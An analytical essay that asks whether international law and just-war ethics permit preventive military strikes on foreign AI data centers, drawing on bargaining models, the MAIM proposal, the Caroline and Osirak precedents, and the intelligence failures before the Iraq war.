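Political scientists usually explain preventive attacks as the result of a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree to the terms the war would produce and avoid the destruction. One of his answers is that a rising state can promise to be generous later, but nothing holds it to the promise once it is strong. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack, because it fears the peace terms a stronger neighbour would impose. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment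 Problem* (2006), which shows that bargaining can fail when power shifts far enough and fast enough.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory and influence worth 100 in total. A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can therefore expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting now. If B builds advanced AI, A's chance of winning falls to 30%. B could then expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it would not settle for less, and A could expect at most 40.

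A does better by attacking, although a bargain would leave both sides better off. If B gave A 65 and kept 35, each would have more than it expects from war, which is 60 for A and 20 for B. But B can break the bargain as soon as it has the AI.

The general condition follows from the same steps. Let the whole dispute be worth 1, let $p$ be A's chance of winning now, let $\Delta$ be the expected fall in that chance, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two sides' costs of war. Fighting now gives A $p - c_A$. Later, B could get $1 - (p - \Delta) - c_B$ by fighting, which leaves A with at most $p - \Delta + c_B$. So A attacks when

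$$p - c_A > p - \Delta + c_B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \Delta > c_A + c_B.$$

A benefits from attacking when the expected shift in power exceeds the total losses from fighting. The model leaves out anything A gains while it waits and assumes the war settles the dispute for good. A raid that only delayed B's project would be worth less to A.

The answer is sensitive to what A assumes about B's project and about the war:

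| What A assumes | Value to A of attacking now | Most A can expect by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's project is certain to succeed | 60 | 40 | Attack |
| B's project has a one-in-four chance | 60 | 70 | Wait |
| The project will succeed, but A's chance of winning falls only to 55% | 60 | 65 | Wait |
| The project will succeed, but war costs each side 25 | 45 | 55 | Wait |

The first two rows differ only in A's estimate of the chance that the project will work. At even odds, attacking and waiting are equally good, but at three in four, attacking looks better, 60 against 50. An intelligence service that reported three in four when the evidence supported one in four would therefore make an unnecessary war look prudent.

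War between nuclear powers could do more damage than everything in dispute is worth. Early in the Cold War, some Americans nevertheless proposed striking the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew.

### How far AI would shift power

Some analysts doubt that the shift in power would be large enough to justify an attack. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to use it to produce wealth, weapons or influence more cheaply than it could by other means, and sometimes this would fail.

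Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about cyberwar. Russia has had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet its attacks have not caused the general collapse once feared. An AGI might attack more effectively, but it would have no reliable way into systems kept disconnected from outside networks. Believers in superintelligence can reply that the record of human hackers is a poor guide to something far more capable than any human. That may be true, but then no record supports the estimate of how much such a system would shift the balance of power.

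Nuclear weapons make an attack even harder to justify. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", and that if AGI undermines deterrence, states will take great risks to preserve their ability to launch a nuclear strike. A rival therefore has much less reason to attack if deterrence will survive. If it won't, the rival has a strong reason, but would have to attack before the AGI was ready, while the target's nuclear weapons still worked.

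A state could also try to make the shift smaller. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour building resilience over an all-out race. In the worked example, a country that could withstand a rival's lead would be in the third row of the table, where waiting is better than attacking.

### Fear of a rival and fear of an accident

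Fearon's theory concerns a state that fears a rival's strength. A government might instead share MIRI's fear of an accident that kills everyone. Either fear could lead it to raid the same building, but it would otherwise behave quite differently depending on which fear it had.

A government that fears a rival's power wants to reach superintelligence first, or at least not second. It will keep training its own models and would welcome a copy of the rival's. If it instead feared an accident, it would have as much reason to close its own laboratories as foreign ones, and it would have no use for a stolen copy.

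The disputes also call for different remedies. Under the first fear, the rising state may know exactly what it is building and want it anyway, so more information won't help. Its rival lacks a way to hold it to a promise. Under the second, both governments want their people to live but disagree about whether the project is dangerous, so good enough evidence could end the dispute without force. Evidence might not persuade a government that accepts a small chance of disaster for a very large prize because much of the risk falls on other countries.

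A government that fears a rival's AI project will put the rival ahead has good reason to say instead that the project endangers everyone, because that claim is easier to defend in public. The threatened country knows this and will discount the warning unless the government issuing it does something a mere competitor would not, such as stopping its own training runs and admitting foreign inspectors. The MIRI drafts would require their members to do both, while MAIM would let the accusing government continue its own training runs.

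American policy would make a sincere warning hard to believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials came to think the United States had to do everything possible to stop China from reaching AGI first. Stokes counts a large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the balance of power, but he also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That is sensible advice for a competitor, but a government that expected the system to kill everyone would be unlikely to want a copy. A Chinese official who had followed this debate would probably dismiss a later American warning about extinction as a pretext, even if it was correct.

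The two fears overlap. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would probably have to improve extremely quickly, and that is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore have good reason to say that a rival might hold both fears. But when a government bases a single threat on both, the other side can't tell which concession would satisfy that government.

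Specialists may find it easier to agree than governments do. An essay from CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that many experts in both countries have similar concerns about where AI is heading. Their agreement would have to reach policymakers. In a simplified model of the race, RAND researchers found that states will continue to have an incentive to speed up until they create ways of coordinating based on common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side understands the danger and knows the other does too. Threats that look like an attempt to hold a competitor back make common knowledge harder to achieve.

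### Objections to MAIM and Hendrycks's answers

Critics at RAND, MIRI and elsewhere doubt that MAIM would work as proposed. Several of their objections concern what one government can know about another's AI project.

Progress toward superintelligence is hard to observe because satellites show only buildings, and developers can improve their algorithms without new ones. Stokes also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither "discrete nor observable", and he recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue, however, that no state could hide a project large enough to matter, and that spies would find what satellites miss. Their argument is much stronger on whether a project exists than on how close it is to success, which a government would need to know before attacking.

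Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. Governments can detect a nuclear test, but they have no agreed test for superintelligence or a bid for dominance. The clearest candidate is recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call intelligence recursion. But companies already use AI in their research, so the line would have to be drawn partway through a gradual change. States may cross even a clear line. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

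Hendrycks responds that governments should deliberately draw the line between acceptable and destabilizing projects, and use inspections to check. He and his co-authors class the task among the "wicked problems", which keep changing and never get a final solution. The response is reasonable, but it requires rivals to agree on definitions and let inspectors in, so MAIM would need much of the cooperation that made a treaty look unrealistic.

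Developers could also make their projects harder to strike by spreading training over many smaller sites, putting chips underground, or placing them among civilian buildings that an attacker would hesitate to hit. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect training costs to keep rising, so that only large, obvious facilities can do the training. Ordinary data centers are exposed, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) noted after Iran struck several in the Gulf. But a state that expects an attack has reason to accept slower training at sites that are harder to hit. Hendrycks's advice to build far from cities would protect civilians, but it would also mean governments leaving their most valuable projects where a rival can most easily hit them.

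The last objection is that a limited attack might escalate. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, warned in response to the CNAS report that strikes on Chinese data centers would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". Hendrycks and his co-authors want to reduce this danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation beforehand and relying on sabotage much less severe than missile strikes. They expect well-resourced sabotage to delay a project by at least months. If a rival repaired the damage and resumed training, the attacker would have to either accept the project or escalate.

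## Whether law and just-war ethics permit such a strike

The treaty drafts and MAIM both assume that a government may destroy a building in another country before anyone there has attacked. Such a strike is presumptively illegal under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory or political independence. The two exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and force authorized by the Security Council under Chapter VII. Lawyers have long disagreed about how early self-defence may begin, and they still approach the question through a test from the 1840s.

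### The Caroline test and the Charter

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. The American steamer *Caroline* carried men and arms to them from New York. The US government had tried to keep its citizens out of the rebellion, with little success. The British commander planned to destroy the ship at the island, but by nightfall it had returned to its American dock. His men attacked it there anyway, and two people died. They burned the ship and sent it over Niagara Falls.

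Britain claimed that the raid was self-defence. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. *The Law of the Day*, a chapter from a history of the affair, divides this formula into necessity, proportionality and imminence. Another chapter, *The Merits of the Case*, quotes a historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

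Lawyers now commonly apply Webster's strict test to all self-defence. Kearley argues in *Raising the Caroline* that Webster meant it for a narrower situation, in which one state uses force inside another that has done it no legal wrong. In the *Caroline* case, the Americans who helped the rebels were private citizens, and their government had tried to stop them. A strike on a data center in a state that has not joined the treaty fits this situation quite well, since a company may be doing the dangerous work and the state has broken no obligation. So even if Kearley is right, the strict test still applies to the strike Yudkowsky proposes.

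Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, those words rule out any first strike. Many lawyers think that "inherent" kept an older right to act against attacks about to happen. An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, takes this view in defending Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. *A more secure world* (2004), a UN panel's report, sets out the usual compromise, under which a threatened state may strike first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate.

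A strike on a data center under construction comes far too early to meet the imminence requirement. The case for striking a training run days from completion is stronger, and some lawyers would support it by reading "imminent" to include the last chance to prevent an attack. But Article 51 of the UN Charter concerns armed attacks. Nobody at the site is preparing one, and the feared event is an accident.

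A halt treaty also cannot make a non-party's data center unlawful, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't consented to it. The Security Council could, since its decisions bind every UN member. It would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. It would first have to find a threat to the peace, but the threat need not involve malice. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat. A resolution could therefore extend a halt to every country and authorize force to uphold it. But the United States and China, the countries best able to build a superintelligence, could each veto any resolution authorizing a strike on their own territory.

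Separate rules govern what an attacker may hit in an armed conflict. They protect civilian objects, which normally include commercial data centers, unless the object makes an effective contribution to military action. A model that might escape its makers' control makes no such contribution, but a data center that also runs software for an army might.

### The 2002 attempt to widen "imminent"

The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 tried to loosen the requirement of imminence. It argued that the older idea relied on visible signs, such as armies and fleets preparing to attack, which terrorists and "rogue states" with weapons of mass destruction would not give. The United States would therefore act first if necessary, even when it did not know when or where the enemy would attack. The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War* quotes President George W. Bush's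 warning that a country that waited for threats to materialize would have waited too long. The administration called this policy preemption, but a review in The Foreign Service Journal (2005) argued that "preventive war" was more accurate.

In March 2003 even the attorney general of Britain, a close US ally, advised his government that there was no right under international law to use force to forestall dangers beyond an imminent attack. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq that month, they based their formal legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. That September, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that the new argument for striking first challenged the principles on which peace had rested since 1945.

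Annan also appointed the United Nations panel that wrote the 2004 report, which opposed any rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51. The panel instead proposed that before authorizing force, the Security Council ask how serious and clear the threat is, whether averting it is the real purpose, whether the alternatives have run out, whether the planned force is the minimum needed, and whether it has a reasonable chance of success, with consequences no worse than those of inaction.

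Some American scholars were more open to letting states act in self-defence earlier than the law allows. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, modelled a state's decision to attack a "rogue" state and concluded that the law might properly allow this under certain conditions. *The "Bush doctrine"*, a law-review article, objects that the UN Charter tries to reduce international violence to zero even though some uses of force would leave the world better off. These are arguments for changing the law, and governments did not take them up.

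The case for bombing data centers rests on the same argument as Bush's 2002 strategy, that the danger is too great to wait for certainty. It requires a larger exception, though, because the enemies Bush had in mind at least wanted to harm the United States.

### When fear of the future justifies force

A strike can be illegal and still morally right, so the moral case has to be examined separately. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects preventive war because it kills soldiers who are going about legitimate business and may never threaten anyone. But he thinks Webster's test is too strict, and would allow a first strike in response to a "sufficient threat", which he defines as a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. Boasts and insults don't count, and neither does the military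 build-up of an ordinary arms race, unless it breaks a limit the two sides have openly or tacitly agreed on.

Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks what would happen if every state were allowed to wage preventive war. If India may attack Pakistan over an estimate of what Pakistan will do in ten years, Pakistan may do the same to India, and each then has a further reason to go first. Luban argues that war would become too frequent and routine. He supports the ban on striking first mainly because it prevents wars, and less because it protects sovereignty. He would allow an exception for serious threats from rogue states, which he defines as states with a violent ideology and record that are building up the means to do harm. McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, calls this kind of objection to a general permission perhaps the most compelling one against preventive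 war, and adds that aggressors could use the permission as a pretext.

A writer in The American Conservative, himself an opponent of preventive war, pointed out that the invasion of Iraq had not yet led other states to imitate it. This is only weak evidence against Luban's prediction, because he was describing what happens when states accept a licence for preventive war, and in the case of Iraq they had refused to accept one. Luban's objection applies less to the treaty drafts, which set a numerical limit, than to MAIM, which leaves each government to judge its rival.

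Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, think that both a blanket ban and a free hand are too dangerous, since inaction also costs lives. They would permit preventive force under a procedure that makes errors expensive:

1. The state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of states and presents its evidence to the Security Council.
2. It agrees in advance to let an impartial body examine the results.
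3. After the attack, that body compares what governments on both sides of the debate had claimed with what turned out to be true, and judges whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, penalties fall on the attacker or on the states that opposed it.

If the Council blocks the proposal, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. The paper suggests that a strong state could place assets in escrow so that it couldn't refuse to pay compensation. It also suggests that the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural votes can't be vetoed.

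For AI, the review would be hard to carry out. After the 2003 invasion, investigators could search Iraq for weapons and compare what they found with the prewar claims. After a strike on a data center, they might establish how many chips it had held and how much training had been done. They could hardly establish that the model would have killed everyone, because it would never have been finished. The scheme would discourage governments from lying about the size of a project, but would do little to make them more careful in forecasting its danger. The democratic coalition would also leave out China, which the MIRI plan needs as a founder.

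### Four cases

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six Day War, passes Walzer's test. In the three weeks before it, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who soon had to go home. Walzer calls the strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation, although he thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war and concedes that Israel's need was not "instant and overwhelming".

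Law texts usually treat Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt as the classic example of justified preemption, according to History News Network, and the Security Council voted down a Soviet draft that condemned Israel. Walzer also accepts the strike, although he thinks Egypt probably wasn't going to attack. But the troops, the blockade and the threats were visible to everyone. A government that bombed a data center could cite only the building and a forecast of the danger.

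**Osirak, 1981.** Israel again claimed self-defence when it bombed the Iraqi reactor. It argued that bombing the reactor once it was running would have scattered radioactive material over Baghdad. That argument bears on the last part of Walzer's test, and Iraq was openly hostile to Israel, but an unfinished reactor was not active preparation for an attack. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted by fifteen votes to none with the United States in favour, condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress.

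The UN Security Council resolution condemning Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, while Israel had not joined. It also affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent for striking states outside a treaty, but legally it is a precedent for condemning such a state when it strikes a member. The resolution imposed no sanctions, which suggests that condemnation may have few consequences.

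**A treaty party caught cheating.** If a country breaks a treaty, the other parties may suspend their own obligations or impose sanctions, but they need a separate ground for using force. A defender of the strike can argue that the country consented to it by joining a treaty containing Article XII, much as a government may invite foreign troops onto its soil. But Buchanan and Keohane note that under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the ban on preventive force overrides other treaties. Governments can also usually withdraw their consent, and one that has expelled the inspectors has presumably done so.

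The history of such clauses isn't encouraging. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus in a treaty that let each of them take action alone if the three could not agree. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. The African Union's founding treaty is stricter. It lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide and other grave crimes, but only after the members' assembly decides to. Article XII is closer to the Cyprus treaty, since it lets a single member act without a vote.

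The moral case for a strike is somewhat better than the legal one. Walzer's exception for broken limits covers a country that secretly exceeds an agreed limit on AI development, and the country's deception makes a harmless explanation harder to believe. He would still ask whether the country meant to injure anyone, since it may only have wanted to make money.

If a country outside the treaty openly builds a center with 100,000 AI chips to sell services abroad, it has broken no promise, threatened nobody and prepared no attack. Striking it without a Security Council mandate would be illegal on any ordinary reading of the UN Charter. The strike would also fail Walzer's test, because the case could meet only the last condition, that waiting increases the danger. Yudkowsky's proposal depends on justifying such a strike, since he would permit one while the cluster is being built.

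### A builder who means no harm

Luban's exception for rogue states would not cover this kind of danger. He excludes threats to a state's economic interests, and threats whose gravity is unrelated to what the target does intentionally, because including them would justify too many wars. The builders of a data center act deliberately, but they don't intend the catastrophe. If such dangers counted, one state might claim a right to bomb another's coal plants over climate change, or its virology laboratory over the risk of a pandemic. A defender of such strikes could restrict the rule to dangers that might end humanity, but governments would then have to agree on which dangers those are, and they disagree about whether AI is one of them.

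McMahan's theory supports the defenders better, because it holds that people can lose their protection from attack without meaning any harm. He separates two ways of justifying a killing. People are *liable* to attack if they are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm and attacking them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. Killing them then does not wrong them. A *necessity* justification allows an attacker to override the rights of people who are not liable in order to prevent a greater evil, but the attacker still wrongs them and owes compensation. The attack must save more people than it kills if their deaths are a side effect, and many more if the attacker intends their deaths as a means.

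McMahan thinks preventive war would seldom be justified if it had to rely on necessity alone. The deaths it causes are nearly certain, while the harms it might prevent are speculative and count for less. Only harms "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" would still outweigh those deaths. Defenders of an AI strike claim that AI threatens harm on this scale, so they can accept his doubts about ordinary preventive wars and still think their strike would be justified.

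McMahan's example of liability without blame is a careful driver in a well-kept car. A freak event sends the car toward a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing the driver. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because she chose an activity with a small, known risk of killing someone. Other philosophers disagree. If McMahan is right, engineers who train a model that really would kill everyone are probably liable too, whatever they intended, because they chose the work, the harm would be vastly greater, and many of them have heard the warnings.

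Good motives might not protect engineers from being liable to attack either. An engineer may hope to cure diseases, or to keep a worse government from developing advanced AI first. McMahan considers soldiers who enlist for noble reasons and have good grounds to expect that they will fight only just wars, but whose government is secretly planning an unjust one. He thinks they are blameless but can still be liable to attack, because liability depends on what they would in fact do.

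This reliance on the facts also counts against the attackers if the model would have been harmless, because its engineers then threatened nobody. McMahan imagines a horror film fan whose friends hire an actor to stage a murder attempt on him. The man thinks the attack is real and shoots the actor. His belief was reasonable and the actor had caused it, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that this made the actor liable to be killed. Similarly, a government that bombs a harmless project may have acted reasonably on its evidence, but it has still wronged the people it killed.

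A defender might reply that imposing the risk is enough to make someone liable. McMahan does allow that a man who is only considering murder could be liable if this raises his victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10% and there would be no later chance to stop him. But that man is already at fault for considering murder. An AI company that privately believed it was risking everyone's life would be comparably at fault for its recklessness. Engineers who had looked into the danger and reasonably judged it negligible would not be, and well-informed people disagree about how reasonable that judgment is.

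Most people at a data center don't train models. Guards, electricians and cleaners contribute very little to the danger, and families living nearby contribute nothing, so only necessity could justify their deaths. Deaths are easier to avoid in a strike on chips than in the wars McMahan discusses, where the soldiers are themselves the future threat. The attacker needs to destroy only hardware and could telephone a warning first. A warning would give the host country time to ready its air defences, but hardly enough to move 100,000 chips. Any remaining deaths would have to be proportionate, and judging that requires estimating whether the strike would work and how the host country would respond.

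### Whether the strike would be law enforcement

Yudkowsky answers many of these objections by arguing that the strike would enforce a law. Police also use force against people who have attacked nobody, such as a man who stores explosives in his flat. The comparison relies on conditions that hold in a well-run state: citizens live under the state's authority, they can find out what the law forbids, a court that isn't a party to the quarrel decides their case, and the police have to obey the same law.

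| Basis for the strike | Consent | Public rule | Impartial judge | Same rule for the enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article XII, against a treaty party | Given on joining | A published limit | None beforehand; a council of members afterwards | Yes, though under Scher and colleagues' plan the United States and China could block findings against themselves |
| Article XII, against a non-party | None | Published by others | The same council, on which the target has no seat | The same |
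| MAIM | None | None agreed so far | None | No; the attacker may keep training |
| A Security Council mandate | Given by joining the UN | Whatever the resolution sets out | A political body, not a court | Not for the five states with a veto |

Striking a treaty party somewhat resembles policing, but the main difference is that no judge rules before the strike. The drafts omit a prior hearing because a breakout might take only days. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the same trade-off between waiting and acting early. They observe that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop. A standing panel of judges from countries without large AI projects might rule within a day or two if it had to decide only whether a training run exceeded the limit.

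If a state has not joined the agreement, the best the coalition can do is publish the rule, which carries some moral weight. McMahan suggests that people who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less cause to complain if others honestly mistake them for a threat. A government that refused all inspection of a site far above the limit would be in roughly that position. But the people who might die in the building had no say in that refusal.

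A rule that binds its enforcers is also harder to use as a pretext. According to a passage quoted in the Mises Review, the Bush administration's claims about the states it threatened were also true of the United States, yet no one in the administration would have granted those states a right to attack it. The MIRI drafts do better because they bind their own members too. American officials would have to accept that the rule permits a strike on Texas if the United States breaks it.

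## How far the threat estimate can be trusted

A government that bombed a harmless AI project would wrong the people it killed, so it must be able to tell whether the work in a particular building is dangerous. Outsiders can rarely check such judgments, because the accused state keeps its secrets. Iraq is an exception. The United States and Britain invaded it in March 2003 over weapons they believed it had. Their experts then searched the country for more than a year, and official American and British panels read the secret files and published their findings.

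### The estimate of October 2002

On 9 September 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are the most authoritative judgments that the American intelligence agencies write together, and they normally take several months. Durbin wanted this one in three weeks because Congress was already debating military action. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter in a Senate committee's report, the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to that subject.

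In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Most of the agencies also thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. The agencies had high confidence in their judgement about chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, and admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects.

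President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* on Iraq lists the intelligence agencies' main judgments and adds, "These assessments were all wrong." About the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

### Tubes with two possible uses

The nuclear judgment relied heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The agencies learned of the attempt in March 2001 and obtained samples after authorities abroad seized a shipment. Tubes are used both as the rotors of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to enrich it, and as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

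The CIA thought that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy thought them poorly suited to that and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy experts, and noted that Iraq wanted a large number of tubes and did little to hide the purchase. But the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons wrongly called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

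The "most agencies" cited in the estimate did not all agree for the same reasons. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy dismissed the tubes but reached the same conclusion from other signs, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools. Each rejected or doubted a step in the other's reasoning, yet both were counted as supporting the finding. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the version released to the public before the war attributed the dissent to some "specialists" rather than to whole agencies.

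After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that led the search for weapons, concluded that the tubes were for rockets. It attributed their strict specifications, which had looked suspicious, to Iraqi engineers who wanted more accurate rockets, had no time to work out why the old ones missed, and feared a boss who made unreasonable demands.

### Curveball and his supporting witnesses

The judgment that Iraq had biological weapons depended mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on his account but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. American analysts had previously written that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in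 October 2002 they wrote that it had them.

Three other informants, with one report each, seemed to confirm Curveball's story. One later withdrew his account. The CIA had judged another to be a fabricator by early 2002. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning about him that May but never recalled his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate. In February 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech to the UN Security Council, nobody told him about that warning or about the CIA's growing doubts over Curveball. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

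### What inspectors and searchers found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections before the war. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that he had no indication of renewed nuclear activity. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that Iraq was cooperating more and that his remaining work would take months.

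The IAEA had also obtained documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and saw immediately that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. American officials had had access to the same documents since October, but the CIA had not assessed whether they were genuine.

The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei and Blix spoke. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had essentially ended its nuclear work in 1991, had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had no substantial chemical stockpile. Saddam Hussein had hoped to preserve the ability to start again, and Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister, emphasized this intention when he defended the war in 2004. But Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by John Chilcot, pointed out that before the war both governments had spoken of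 weapons Iraq already had.

### What the mistake cost

Estimates of deaths in the Iraq War vary widely because researchers counted different things. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of individual deaths, has documented roughly 190,000 to 210,000 civilians killed by violence since the invasion. Brown University's Costs of War project also counts soldiers and insurgents, and puts direct deaths at about 280,000 to 315,000 over two decades. Household surveys are meant to count everyone who died because of the war, including people who could not reach a hospital. A 2013 survey in PLOS Medicine estimated about 460,000 deaths by mid-2011, with a very wide margin of error. An earlier survey in The Lancet estimated 655,000 by mid-2006, which many other researchers think is too high.

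Many of these people died in the civil war that followed the 2003 invasion or in the later war against Islamic State, and historians disagree about how many of those deaths to attribute to the decision to invade. About 4,500 American and 179 British service members also died.

The governments that invaded Iraq misjudged the cost of the war as well as the threat. The White House budget director had expected it to cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but Congress had provided about $815 billion by 2014. The Costs of War project puts the total for Iraq and Syria at nearly $3 trillion, including veterans' care up to 2050. Britain spent at least £9.2 billion.

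### Where the error came from

It was reasonable to suspect that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because it had used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors and could not account for old stocks. But according to the WMD Commission, analysts came to presume that the suspicion was true, and then required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. They treated evidence against the theory as proof of Iraq's skill at deception. When Iraq said that the aluminum tubes were for rockets, for example, the CIA called this a likely cover story.

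An example shows why this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that each inspection has a chance $d$ of finding some of them if they exist. After $n$ inspections that find nothing, the analyst's confidence should be

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-d)^n}{0.9\,(1-d)^n + 0.1}.$$

If each visit has a 10% chance of success ($d$ = 0.1), 50 empty visits should reduce the analyst's confidence from 90% to about 4%. At 2% per visit, it falls only to 77%. If the analyst assumes that the country hides everything perfectly, $d$ is zero, and confidence stays at 90% no matter how many visits find nothing. Real inspections are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but an analyst who never estimates $d$ cannot say how much an empty search should reduce confidence.

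The Iraq Inquiry found that neither Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee nor its policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. It thought the committee should have formally reassessed its judgments after Blix's report of 14 February 2003, or at the latest after his report of 7 March. Chilcot said the flawed assessments "were not challenged and they should have been" (Fortune, 2016).

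Analysts' doubts also failed to reach leaders. Editors dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the American estimate's summary while matching it to a public paper. The president's daily briefings made it seem that confirmation was mounting when several items came from the same source. In Britain, experts on the defence intelligence staff put in writing their reservations about how firmly a public dossier expressed its claims, but there is no evidence that most members of the Joint Intelligence Committee knew of these reservations. Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence had established the threat "beyond doubt", which it had not.

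Finally, leaders had chosen a policy before they had the estimate. The Iraq Inquiry dates Bush's decision to seek regime change to the end of 2001. In March 2002 Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, complained that a draft paper did not quite show "why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq". In May the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons before the agencies had written a classified estimate for it to summarize.

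Whether this pressure changed the analysis is disputed. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely and found none who had altered a judgment for political reasons, but it did find a climate in which war seemed inevitable and disagreement unwelcome. One Energy Department analyst said his department had not wanted to deny, just before a war, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objects that nobody could therefore say whether excessive White House pressure was part of the problem.

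A government deciding whether to bomb a data center could fail in each of these ways. Its analysts would know that it had publicly promised to stop forbidden projects, and they would probably have little time. The best protection would be an outside review of the evidence before the strike, but the treaty drafts don't include one.

### Threats that governments missed

Intelligence agencies also underestimate threats. In November 1990, American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

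Before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq later admitted to making more than 30,000 litres and to filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. This case shows that governments do not always exaggerate threats.

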